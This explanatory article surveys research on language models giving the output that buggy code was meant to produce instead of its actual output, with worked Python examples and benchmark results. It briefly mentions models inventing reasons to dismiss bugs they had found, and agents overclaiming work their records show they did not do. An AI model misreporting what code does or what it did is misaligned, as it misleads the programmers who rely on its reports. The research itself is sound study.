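# Wishful thinking in language models: why they describe how a process should run instead of how it does run

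## What it means to give the expected result instead of the actual one

Language models often have to describe what a process does, such as what a program returns, how a calculation comes out, or what happened when a series of commands ran. Sometimes a model gives the result the process should have produced, even though the steps as written produce a different one. "Wishful thinking" is a convenient name for this error, which only loosely resembles wishful thinking in people.

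A short program shows the error most clearly. The name of this Python function states its purpose, and its loop contains a bug.

```python
def average(xs):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, len(xs)):
        total = total + xs[i]
    return total / len(xs)
```

Python numbers the items of a list from 0, so a loop that starts at 1 skips the first item, which is the 6 in the list [6, 2, 4].

| Step | What happens | i | total |
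|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | total starts at 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | first pass adds xs[1], which is 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | second pass adds xs[2], which is 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | the function returns 6 / 3 | 2 | 6 |

Carrying out each step of the function as written returns 2.0, the actual outcome. The expected outcome is the result one would predict from the function's name, its purpose or the usual form of such code. Here it is 4.0, because a working average would return (6 + 2 + 4) / 3.

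Suppose someone asks a model what the function returns on this list. The correct answer is 2.0. An answer of 4.0 is an expected-outcome error, because the function would return 4.0, the average of the list, if it had no bug. An answer of 3.0 is also wrong, but it is an arbitrary slip, since it is neither the actual result nor the average. A model might reach it by following the loop correctly to 6 and then dividing by two, the number of items it had added.

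### How a model predicts what a program returns

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by choosing a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns the distribution of language in a large body of text, and post-training then refines the result. None of this runs code, so without access to an interpreter, a model asked about the function above can only write what its training makes likely after such a question. The digits may come from something inside the network that works like execution or from long familiarity with functions called average, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

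Models do better when they first write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought. For the function above, it might give the value of total after each pass. Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before they answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) traces such models back to OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and reports that researchers increasingly doubt that the intermediate text reflects how the model arrives at its answer. A chain of thought can look like an execution trace, the line-by-line record of a run, even if the model didn't get the values by following the code line by line. The table above is a real execution trace, and the values in each row make up the program state at that moment.

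Output prediction is the task of saying what a program returns on a given input without running it. The standard test is *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024), which has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with an input. Gu and colleagues had Code Llama 34B write about 102,000 candidate functions built around common operations on strings, lists and dictionaries. They then filtered out functions with heavy arithmetic, randomness or long runs, so that a good programmer could solve the rest in about a minute each without taking notes. A script grades the model's answers by comparing them with the real outputs. GPT-4 scored 63% when it answered at once and about 82% with a chain of thought.

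Those scores are now out of date. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models without tools on 371 longer programs in Python and C++, most of them solutions to programming contests. On the shorter runs, the best model, gpt-5.6-sol, predicted 93.0% of outputs correctly with high reasoning and 46.2% with minimum reasoning. A score for output prediction therefore means little without the reasoning setting. The study also tested whether models could predict the program state at a fixed point in the run, which is harder than the output to guess from a program's general purpose.

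### Why the error rate is the wrong measure

A model shows this tendency if, when the expected and actual outcomes differ, it gives the expected one more often than arbitrary slips would. The most important condition is that the outcomes differ. If the loop had started at 0, both would be 4.0, and a model that ignored the loop would still get full marks.

Tests built from correct programs have this problem. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, took the reference solutions to 427 programming tasks, chose 12 inputs for each and found that four reasoning models scored between 85% and 98%. But a correct solution does what its name and form suggest, at least on ordinary inputs, so a model's expectations can help it on such a test and will rarely mislead it. *Assessing Coherency and Consistency of Code Execution Reasoning by Large Language Models*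 offers a partial remedy by also checking whether the intermediate values a model predicts are consistent with each other, to rule out correct outputs reached by a shortcut.

A low score is no better as evidence, because models fail in many ways unrelated to expectation. Abdollahi and colleagues sorted the failures they saw into nine kinds, and plain miscalculation was by far the most common. Gemini 2.5 Flash calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + (4/2) as 9 and counted 96 items in a list of 100. In another case, it worked out the string "aaayyyaba" correctly and then reported "aaayyyaab". No one could have predicted these wrong answers from the purpose of the program.

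The evidence for wishful thinking is how often a model's wrong answers match the expected result. Suppose two models each fail on 40 of 100 buggy functions, and one gives the expected result in 36 of its failures while the other does so in 3. Their error rates are identical, but only the first would regularly make a broken function look correct to a programmer.

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) scored answers this way in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*. They wrote three versions of each of 45 short Python functions. In one version, the name or comment agrees with the code. In the other two, a small edit makes them disagree, such as changing "even" to "odd" in the name. They recorded whether each answer matched the execution, the misleading cue, both or neither, which correspond to 2.0, 4.0 and 3.0 above. They point out that marking answers only as right or wrong would hide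 whether the cue had influenced the model. Across four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell by an average of 39.7 percentage points when cue and code disagreed, and in the worst case 49% of all answers followed the cue.

Two features of that design affect what the results can show. A function that tests for even numbers returns only true or false, so any wrong true-or-false answer must equal the expected outcome, and counting matches proves nothing for such items. The comparison with the agreeing version addresses this problem because the code is nearly the same and about as hard to follow, so ordinary slips should be about as common in both. Abdelsalam and colleagues also kept only pairs on which the conflict had misled at least one of their models, so their experiment establishes that the tendency exists in small models but doesn't estimate how often it occurs in everyday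 code.

Single answers are harder still to classify, as two of GPT-4's failures on CRUXEval show. One function takes two strings, called prefix and s, and uses Python's removeprefix in an unusual way, to remove s from the front of prefix. Given "hymi" and "hymifulhxhzpnyihyf", it has nothing to remove and returns "hymi". GPT-4 answered "fulhxhzpnyihyf", which is what remains after removing prefix from s, and Gu and colleagues suspect that the variable name misled it. That looks like an expected-outcome error. Another function strips any a's from the end of a string and then any e's. On "xxxxaaee" the first step does nothing, because the string ends in e, and the result is "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx". It may have taken the purpose to be "remove trailing a's and e's", or it may just have done the two steps in the wrong order. Telling these explanations apart requires many cases, with the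 expected outcome fixed in advance.

Other researchers describe the same pattern. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, note that a model shown a familiar sorting program with a small change often just guesses the usual sorted list. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, found the same pattern with counterfeit programs, which are model-written programs that are wrong but look right and pass weak checks.

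### Hallucination, lying and lack of skill

Hallucination is the usual word for a model's plausible falsehoods. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a model asked three times for Kalai's birthday gave three different wrong dates. The model lacked the fact and could not have worked it out from the question, whereas the question about the function above contains everything needed to answer it. Kalai and colleagues call falsehoods that contradict the prompt "intrinsic" hallucinations. Expected-outcome errors would fall under that term, but it is much broader. It also covers their example of counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", where models gave answers from 2 to 7. The correct count is 1, and nothing about the word makes any of the wrong answers the expected one.

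In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can have the information it needs and still answer wrongly. In one example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. In a companion test, models had to choose between two similar scientists when one detail ruled out the more obvious candidate. Many chose wrongly even though they answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts alone. Neither test asked models to report what a process does, so these mistakes are related to the expected-outcome error but are not instances of it. They do show that missing knowledge cannot explain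 every confident mistake.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as stating something that differs from what one believes, with the intent that the listener accept it. It treats a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a falsehood. By that standard, a model that says 4.0 every time it is asked neutrally is inaccurate but honest. If it said 2.0 when asked neutrally and 4.0 when a prompt gave it a reason to vouch for the code, the second answer would count as a lie. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that honesty has no workable definition for a model when researchers cannot tell what, if anything, it assesses to be true. Whether a model is lying becomes a pressing question when an agent overclaims by reporting work that its own record shows it did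 not do. For output prediction, one can usually leave the question open, because the definition of an expected-outcome error refers only to the answer and the program.

This tendency is harder to separate from lack of skill. Current systems can follow short pieces of code. In *FM-Agent (2026)*, a paper on checking large programs with language models, Claude Code predicted 438 of 444 results correctly. But a model that loses track of a difficult loop still has to give an answer, and the expected result is a sensible guess, so weak skill strengthens the tendency. Repeating the question with the function renamed from average to f, and nothing else changed, helps to tell the two apart. If the model now answers 2.0, it could follow the loop all along and the name had misled it. If it still answers 4.0, the cause may be the familiar shape of the code, or the model may be unable to trace it.

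### Wishful thinking without a wish

In psychology, wishful thinking means judging an outcome more likely because one wants it. Before the 2016 US presidential election, Tappin, van der Leer and McKay (2017), in *The Heart Trumps the Head*, asked 900 people whom they wanted and whom they expected to win, and then showed them new evidence. People revised their forecasts more when the evidence favoured the candidate they wanted, whether or not it agreed with what they had expected. In *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, participants judged which of two factories they were visiting from the goods that came past, and needed weaker evidence to conclude that it was the one they preferred. *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, however, reports searching for a truly motivational bias and finding none.

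Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025), in *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for this human bias in models. In a typical prompt, the model was told that simulated trials put the chance of an event at 50% and then had to estimate that chance itself, so an unbiased answer would be 50%. The prompts varied how desirable the event was for a character the model played, from very bad to very good. The events came from four settings: drawing balls from an urn, a hurricane, American football, and quidditch, the sport from the Harry Potter books.

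The first experiment covered 360 combinations of conditions, with ten runs of each on GPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek V3. Only two models showed a clear bias, and only when playing a character in a sports scenario; no similar bias appeared with the urn. Sonnet 3.7 put the chance of the football result at 66.5% when its character badly wanted it and at 40.0% when its character dreaded it. The figures for DeepSeek V3 on quidditch were 62.5% and 33.0%.

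A second experiment kept only the urn and raised the number of models to ten. Some prompts also said that the character felt hopeful and told the model to take the character's emotions into account. With these prompts, three models shifted their estimates in the direction of the character's interest. But three models, including two of those, also raised their estimates when the hopeful character had nothing at stake, which looks more like a response to the word "hopeful" than an effect of desire. Yongsatianchot and Marsella used models available in early 2025 and did not systematically test other wordings. Where the bias appeared, the desire belonged to a character in the prompt.

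A model can give the expected result instead of the actual one even if neither it nor any character wants that result. Nobody in the example stands to gain if the average is 4.0. Desire and expectation would favour different answers when the expected outcome is unwelcome. For example, a programmer might write a function named always_crash to test an alarm, but a bug makes it finish normally. A bias towards desirable outcomes would favour the answer that the function finishes, at least for anyone who dislikes crashes, while the tendency described here would favour the answer that it crashes.

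## Running faulty code as though it were correct

Gu, Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of this tendency in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*. They studied how well models understand incorrect programs written by models, because a model needs this understanding to check and repair its own code. They tested versions of Code Llama, StarCoder and DeepSeek's coding model, along with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results describe an earlier generation.

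### Collecting programs that look right

The programs came from three sets of problems. HumanEval has 164 fairly simple Python tasks, the LeetCode set has 130 problems of the kind used in programming interviews, and the English part of ODEX has 479 tasks that often use libraries such as numpy and pandas. Gu, Li and colleagues had the open models write 200 programs for each HumanEval and LeetCode problem and 50 for each ODEX problem. They used a moderate temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, so the model might plausibly have given a user any of these programs.

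A wrong program counted as a counterfeit only if it passed a weak check. On HumanEval, it had to pass more than 10% of an extended set of tests. On LeetCode, it had to finish within the time limit and give a wrong answer. On ODEX, it had to be valid Python of fewer than 500 characters. For each problem, the researchers kept five correct programs and five counterfeits.

The fault in a counterfeit can be small. In one example, a function called multiply should return the product of the last digits of two numbers, so 148 and 412 should give 8 × 2 = 16. The model wrote `a % 10 * b % 10`, where `% 10` takes the last digit. Python evaluates this from left to right, so it multiplies 8 by 412 instead of 2, then takes the last digit of 3,296, which is 6. The same code correctly returns 0 for 2020 and 1851.

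### Predicting what a counterfeit returns

For output prediction, Gu, Li and colleagues used only the HumanEval and LeetCode programs, because many ODEX programs modify files. They filtered out long runs and heavy arithmetic, which left nearly 10,000 program-input pairs. They also removed the problem statement so that a model had to work from the code. The function's name and any comments inside it remained.

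The prompt included an instruction to give the output of the code as written, even if the function was incorrect. In the version without a chain of thought, one of the worked examples was a function called add_one that adds 2, so the correct output for an input of 17 was 19.

Gu, Li and colleagues then split the cases into correct programs, counterfeits that pass the test in question, and counterfeits that fail it. The program multiply would be a passing counterfeit on the inputs 2020 and 1851 and a failing one on 148 and 412. For each failing case, they checked whether the model had given the output of a correct program, an answer fixed in advance.

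Most models predicted the outputs of correct programs much better than those of failing counterfeits. For the failing ones, they often gave the correct program's output, in some cases more often than the true output. GPT-4 made this error much less often. Part of its advantage may come from the set-up, because only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a chain of thought. The researchers had tried this with the other models, but it didn't help. They also tested the two GPT models on only part of the data, and neither had written any of the counterfeits.

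GPT-4's failures are still the most informative because we can read its chain of thought. In one, the function sort_even should sort the values at even positions in a list and leave the others in place. This version has the same logic as the counterfeit, with the loop written out.

```python
def sort_even(xs):
    evens = sorted(xs[::2])
    odds = xs[1::2]
    result = []
    for a, b in zip(evens, odds):
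        result.extend([a, b])
    return result
```

Given [1, 2, 3], the function puts 1 and 3 in evens and 2 in odds. Python's zip then pairs the items of the two lists and stops when the shorter one runs out. It makes only one pair, 1 and 2, so the function drops the 3 and returns [1, 2]. GPT-4 correctly wrote that zip stops at the end of the shorter list, but still gave the output as [1, 2, 3], which is what a correct function would return.

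In another case GPT-4 gave a false reason for ignoring a faulty line. The line came at the start of a function that checks whether brackets match, and it returns False whenever the text contains a closing bracket. Given "()", GPT-4 wrote that the text contains a closing bracket but that the line has no effect because this bracket comes after the opening one. The order of the brackets matters in a working bracket checker, but this line ignores it. The function can only return True or False, so without this explanation, the match between GPT-4's answer and the expected one would prove little.

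A third case is less clear. A function was meant to put an 8 between the numbers of a list, but it also repeated some of the numbers. GPT-4 described each step correctly, but when it added 6, 8 and 3 to [5, 8, 6], it left out one 6 and wrote [5, 8, 6, 8, 3]. A correct function would have built that list by then, but GPT-4 could also have produced it by accidentally skipping a repeated number. Gu, Li and colleagues leave open whether the expected result influenced the model.

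### Is faulty code just harder to follow?

A bug can make code strange, and strange code may be harder to trace. Models would then do worse on counterfeits even if they didn't tend to assume that code works.

The passing counterfeits are a control for the possibility that bugs make code hard to trace. They contain bugs too, so if that were the problem, models should also do worse on them than on correct programs. If models do badly only when the bug changes the result, the strangeness of the code is a poor explanation. But the control has two weaknesses. A model that ignores the code will still be right on every passing counterfeit. Inputs on which a bug makes no difference are also often easy ones; for example, multiplying 0 by 1851 takes less work than multiplying 8 by 412.

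Counting how often a model's answers match the correct program's output helps show whether it treats faulty code as correct, but a model may also give that output when the code is too hard for it to follow. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of expectation, researchers need programs that are equally hard to follow but differ in whether they suggest a particular result.

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues built such a comparison in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 112 common list functions, such as sorting and searching, with clear names. They then made a faulty version of each by changing one operator, keyword or number, for example "<" to "<=". The faulty version had to run without error and return something different from the original. When several versions qualified, they chose the one that ran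 closest to the same lines as the original, so that the two would be about equally difficult.

They did the same to 100 programs that a computer had randomly assembled from basic list operations. These programs have names like f1 and v1 and serve no purpose, so nothing about them suggests what they should return. If small changes made code harder to trace, accuracy should fall on these programs too.

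| Model and release date | Familiar function, correct | Changed familiar function, correct | Changed familiar function, original's output given | Random program, correct | Changed random program, correct | Changed random program, original's output given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B, November 2023 | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% | 45.8% | 45.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 100.0% | 80.1% | 16.0% | 91.3% | 93.5% | 0.2% |
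| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, November 2024 | 99.6% | 73.4% | 26.1% | 85.7% | 87.2% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 0.6% | 97.7% | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B, March 2025 | 100.0% | 95.7% | 3.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 0.1% |

Changing a random program made almost no difference to accuracy. Changing a familiar function lowered DeepSeek-Coder 33B's accuracy by more than 54 percentage points, and in most of its failures it gave the original function's output. GPT-4o was more accurate on changed random programs (93.5%) than on changed familiar functions (80.1%), even though the random programs had no helpful names. That comparison is rough because the two sets differ in other ways. The effect of the change within each set is much harder to attribute to difficulty.

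Yang and colleagues call the error "reversion". They left out programs that return true or false when they calculated how often it happened. The familiar functions in their experiment kept both their names and their usual form, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two misled the models.

Some of the effect probably came from the models having seen the same programs in training. The study also used solutions to LeetCode contests, some from before the models' training data ended and some from after. On the older solutions, DeepSeek-Coder 33B gave the original program's output for 29.8% of the changed programs. It made the opposite mistake, giving the changed program's output for the original, in 10.6% of cases, which roughly indicates how often an error matches the other version's output by chance. On the newer solutions the figures were 16.0% and 12.8%, so the gap shrank from 19.2 percentage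 points to 3.2. For GPT-4o it shrank from 10.8 points to 4.9. The remaining gap can't easily come from memory of the particular program, and Yang and colleagues attribute it to common patterns in code.

### How far the error has shrunk

On the short, familiar functions, reversion fell from more than half of answers in the 2023 models to between 0% and 3% in the reasoning models of early 2025.

Most of that fall came from models making fewer mistakes of any kind. GPT-4o failed on about 20% of the changed functions and reverted on 16%, so roughly four in five of its failures were reversions. QwQ-32B failed on only 4.3%, but about 70% of those failures were reversions. DeepSeek-R1 also failed rarely, and only about a third of its failures were reversions. These shares are approximate because the failure rates include true-or-false answers and the reversion rates don't.

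The newer models still preferred familiar code. In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues showed models the original and changed versions of a program and asked them to choose the one they were more confident about and predict its output. The prompt didn't mention that anyone had altered either program. The three reasoning models chose the original at least 95% of the time with the familiar functions, but only about half the time with the random programs. When they did choose the changed function, they never mistakenly gave the original's output. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B rarely chose the changed function, and when it did, it gave the original's output in 69.2% of cases.

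All the models in this study wrote a chain of thought, and the reasoning models wrote very long ones, so the low rates from early 2025 can't be assumed to hold for a model that answers without one. Chen and colleagues found that gpt-5.6-sol scored almost 47 points lower on longer programs with minimum reasoning than with high reasoning. That is a reason for caution, though it doesn't show how many of the extra errors were the results that correct code would have produced.

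*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 newer models on a related task without requesting a chain of thought. The 500 cases came from a competition for program-checking software. Each paired a C program with a property, such as "this program always terminates", and models had to say whether the property held. It held in half the cases, so a model that assumed every program was correct would get that half right and miss every violation.

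Several models tended to judge that the property held even when it didn't. All 14 recognised at least 84% of the cases in which it held, but four caught fewer than half of the violations. Model size didn't explain the difference. The Mistral models caught between 41% and 51% of violations, whether they had 8 billion parameters or 675 billion. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, recognising 98.3% of the cases in which the property held and 92.0% of the violations, but it caught only 77.7% of the violations in programs of 101 to 200 lines. DeepSeek R1, which has a built-in chain of thought, did not do meaningfully better than DeepSeek V3.2.

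This imbalance can also be explained without wishful thinking. To catch a violation, a model has to find a case that breaks the program, and a model that finds none will answer that the property holds. Bayer and colleagues had a language model sort the 1,069 missed violations, and missed edge cases were the most common cause (44%). But in 27% of the missed violations, the tested model had found the bug and then produced an argument that it was harmless.

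In one such case, a program repeatedly subtracts 2 from a whole number that can't be negative and stops when it reaches 0. If the number starts odd, it reaches 1, and the next subtraction wraps it round to the largest value the variable can hold. That value is also odd, so the program never reaches 0. Mistral Large 3 identified the wrapping but still concluded that the program must eventually stop. GPT-4 had made the same kind of mistake two years earlier with the closing bracket.

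Work on teaching also shows signs of this habit. *PyMETA* (2026) asked models to label errors in students' Python programs, and they chose "logic error" too often. They sometimes discussed logic that the program never reached because an earlier error had stopped it. *PyMETA* concludes that models tend to reason first about what the code is intended to do. The evidence about how they reached their answers is indirect, because it comes from their labels and explanations, and the study didn't have them simulate the programs line by line.

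A benchmark task in *Think Fast* (2026) shows a model up to 15 tests and a Python function with one deliberate bug, and asks which tests the function passes. A model that treated every function as correct would always predict a pass, and would be right on only 52.5% of the 4,050 predictions.

### From misreading a program to failing to repair it

Gu, Li and colleagues also asked models to judge whether programs were correct and to repair the wrong ones. They restored the problem statement for the judgements. Accuracy was mostly near 60%, compared with 50% for guessing, and the most common mistake was accepting a counterfeit as correct. Only GPT-4 was clearly more likely to reject programs that failed many tests than programs that failed few.

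Sometimes a model found the fault but dismissed it. One counterfeit should return the largest number smaller than n that divides n evenly. It tries every number from n − 1 down to 2 but not 1, so for any prime, such as 7, it returns nothing instead of 1. The model noted that the function might return nothing, but considered this only for inputs of 0 and 1. It treated those inputs as outside the task and declared the program correct for every whole number above 1.

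To test repair, the researchers told a model that a counterfeit failed some hidden tests, without saying which. The model had to explain the fault and then write a corrected program. They sampled 50 attempts for each counterfeit and compared the success rate with that of asking the model to write a new program from scratch. Starting from scratch usually worked better. Even in the setting most favourable to repair, DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, repair had the higher success rate on only 35 of 81 problems.

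A model that reads a faulty program as if it were correct has no fault to explain, so the results on output prediction and repair are consistent with each other. But the comparison doesn't prove that one causes the other. A faulty program in the prompt may also make the model more likely to write a similar one, even if it reads the program accurately.

Gu, Li and colleagues did not find that models are especially blind to their own mistakes, which people sometimes give as a reason for having a second model check the first one's work. A model's counterfeits confused other models about as much as they confused the model that wrote them. Counterfeits for problems that a model usually solved were only slightly easier to run and repair, and not reliably easier to spot. All the counterfeits came from the open models, so the study doesn't show whether GPT-4 would have been fooled by its own.

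Newer models show a similar connection between reading and repair on real software. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, gave three models, including GPT-5, 832 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of faults in Java projects. Along with each repair, a model had to identify the tests that expose the bug, predict which lines those tests run, or write a new test that exposes it. Depending on the model and task, 21.0% to 55.9% of the repairs passed the developers' tests. Models named exactly the right tests for only 23.0% to 40.9% of the bugs. The researchers examined 44 poor predictions of which lines would run, and 39 involved branches such as if and else, where the model has to work out which path the program takes.

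Models that answered the extra question more accurately generally produced better repairs, but in many cases an accurate answer came with a failed repair, or a misreading with a repair that passed. Some bugs may also be easier both to understand and to fix, which would produce the same association. Cai and colleagues counted every kind of misreading, whether or not it matched what the program should have done, so their results concern how misreading code in general relates to repair.

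When models write tests, they often make the opposite mistake. A test gives an input and the output a program should return for it. If a model looked at a buggy function and wrote down the output of a correct one, the test would fail and expose the bug, so an expected-outcome error would be useful here. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that, on average, only 2.98% of the tests models wrote from buggy code exposed the bug in this way. That figure would be low in any case, because many inputs never trigger the bug. But models shown buggy code also wrote far more tests that treat the faulty behaviour as correct than models shown the fixed code. They had followed the code well enough to reproduce the bug's effect, but had assumed that effect was intended.

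The two results are compatible because a model can infer a program's purpose from different sources. With a function called sort_even, the name and the familiar task suggest a result that the code doesn't give. In test writing, the model may have little besides the code to infer the purpose from, so a bug looks like intended behavior.

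## Misleading names, comments and changed language rules

The experiment by Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues did not show whether names or familiar form had misled the models. To separate such cues, researchers change one at a time and check whether the model's answer still matches what the code does. They call each controlled change a perturbation.

Some perturbations change only text that doesn't affect what a program does, such as its names and comments. A model that follows the code should therefore give the same answer. Other perturbations keep the symbols but change the rules of the language, for example by telling the model that a plus sign now means subtraction. A model that follows the new rules should then interpret the same line of code differently.

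### Changing the words and keeping the behaviour

*CODECRASH* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,279 output-prediction questions. Of these, 800 use the short functions of CRUXEval, all named f. The other 479 come from LiveCodeBench and use 85 solutions that people submitted to LeetCode, with meaningful function names. The researchers removed the original comments, made several altered versions of each program and ran every version to check that it still worked.

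This made-up function contains the three kinds of false text they used.

```python
def count_long(words):
    # The loop below never runs.
    n = 0
    for w in words:
        print("This step leaves n unchanged.")
        if len(w) > 3:
            n = n + 1
    return n  # Hint: the result is 0 for short lists.
```

Given ["tree", "sun", "cloud"], count_long returns 2, because two of the words have more than three letters. Python ignores the comments, and the print statement displays a message without affecting the returned value. A model that relied on the false text would answer 0.

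GPT-4o wrote the false text for the study, and the researchers checked it. The descriptive comments and print messages were general statements that plainly contradicted the code. The hints were more plausible and contradicted the correct answer.

Lam and colleagues also made versions without any false text. In one, they replaced names with placeholders, so count_long would become f and its variables Var_1, Var_2 and so on. In another, they rewrote conditions in a roundabout but equivalent form. They also inserted irrelevant code, such as branches that can never run. The table gives the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when models answered without a chain of thought.

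| Change to the program | CRUXEval functions | LeetCode solutions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Roundabout conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Irrelevant code | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| Placeholder names, roundabout conditions and irrelevant code together | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| False comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| False print messages | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
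| False hints | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 |

Placeholder names lowered scores much more on the LeetCode solutions than on the CRUXEval functions, which had uninformative function names to begin with. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the LeetCode solutions fell from 73.8% to 57.1%, even though the renamed programs behaved the same.

A placeholder doesn't suggest any particular result, so these extra mistakes are not expected-outcome errors. They show that the names helped the models reach some of their correct answers. Renamed code may also be harder to follow, since Var_3 is easier to confuse with Var_4 than total is with count. But the variables in the CRUXEval functions were renamed too, and accuracy there hardly changed. Marinov and colleagues cite a similar result for CodeBERT, an older code model. Wang and colleagues found in 2024 that it became much worse at analysing programs when they replaced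 the names with nonsense or misleading ones.

False comments lowered scores by 13.5 points, though a comment can't change what a program returns. The models may have taken the comments as true, or the extra text may have distracted them. Irrelevant code lowered scores by 6.5 points, even though it contained no false statements, so clutter alone does some harm. Telling these two explanations apart would require counting the answers that match the false text, as Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues did in their study.

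Models also differed in which kind of false text misled them more. On the LeetCode solutions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7.1 points to false comments and 32.1 to false hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34.2 to comments and 12.9 to hints. A test that used only one kind would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order for the other.

Comments in real code are usually true, so a model could reasonably rely on them. Lam and colleagues removed that reason by telling three models to ignore comments and anything else that wasn't code. The instruction made almost no difference when the models answered at once. DeepSeek-V3 scored 67.8% on the unaltered LeetCode solutions, 39.7% with false comments, and 41.8% with false comments and the instruction. With false comments, GPT-4o scored 45.7% without the instruction and 45.9% with it. The instruction helped more when DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain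 of thought, raising its score from 70.2% to 82.1%, still 10 points below its chain-of-thought score without false comments.

Accuracy can hide the effect of false text. Lam and colleagues also gave models an output and asked for an input that would produce it, and false comments slightly improved the average score. The comments encouraged models to wrongly ignore part of the program, but a model that did so could still find a correct answer, because many inputs can give the same output and any of them counts.

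### Does working through the steps help?

Lam and colleagues repeated the test with a chain of thought. This raised accuracy on the unaltered programs, from 68.8% to 91.8% for GPT-4o, so they compared relative losses. A fall from 80% to 60%, for example, is a relative loss of 25%.

A chain of thought helped most with false hints, reducing the average loss from 19.7% to 6.2%. With false comments, it reduced the average loss from 24.1% to 14.9%. Across all the kinds of change it combined, the final version of *CodeCrash* gives an average loss of 23.2% without a chain of thought and 13.8% with one.

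A chain of thought helped least with false print messages, where the loss fell from 23.6% to 19.6%. A print statement runs, so a model tracing the program has to deal with it, and models often incorporated the message into their reasoning. For Qwen2.5 14B, the loss rose from 33.1% without a chain of thought to 43.4% with one.

False comments could also make a chain of thought shorter. As Lam and colleagues added more false comments to the CRUXEval functions, the average length of Qwen2.5 72B's reasoning fell from 295 tokens to 275. They suggest that the model sometimes reached a conclusion before it had analysed the code properly. The reasoning model QwQ-32B instead produced longer reasoning, up from 1,391 tokens to 1,814, as it tried to resolve the contradictions.

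The three reasoning models in the study, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, scored above 93% on the unaltered programs and still did well after most changes. False hints lowered the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by only 0.6 to 2.3 points, but both models wrote about two to three times as many reasoning tokens. On the LeetCode solutions, o3-mini's score fell much further, from 99.0% to 79.3% at its low reasoning setting and from 100% to 71.6% at its high one.

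So more reasoning did not protect o3-mini. Some of its runs with hints reached the 20,000-token limit, and answers cut off there may account for part of the loss, but they can't account for all of it. If every lost answer had run to the limit, the average length would have been above 5,600 tokens, but it was 3,767.

On 4 of the 479 LeetCode questions, a false hint also sent QwQ-32B into a loop of more than 32,000 tokens. In the case that Lam and colleagues examined closely, the model worked out the correct output early on but noticed that the hint contradicted it. It checked its work again and again, then invented explanations for the difference, and finally wrote "Hmm" more than 12,000 times without settling on the result.

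These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kinds of change to problems from two other programming sites and tested 26 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. Accuracy fell by 14.1% on average. But the models' code reasoning scores before any change ranged from 28.8% to 98.1%, so the average drop is a poor guide to how much the best models were affected.

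### When plus means minus

Programmers can redefine familiar symbols. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python class whose plus sign subtracts, so "adding" objects that hold 10 and 3 gives 7. The paper introduces PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark that tests whether models can follow such changes.

Its programs use a small language that resembles C, with whole-number variables, if and else, while loops and a few other commands. Each prompt contains the language's grammar, a complete set of formal rules for running it, and a program. The model is instructed to predict the final value of every variable using only those rules.

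A formal rule describes one step of a run. The rule for a plus sign in the changed language, slightly simplified, looks like this.

```
v3 = v1 - v2
-------------------
<v1 + v2, σ>  →  v3
```

The part below the line shows that when a program in state σ reaches an expression with a value on each side of a plus sign, a single value v3 replaces the expression. The part above the line shows how to calculate v3, here by subtraction. The ordinary rule differs only in having v1 + v2 above the line.

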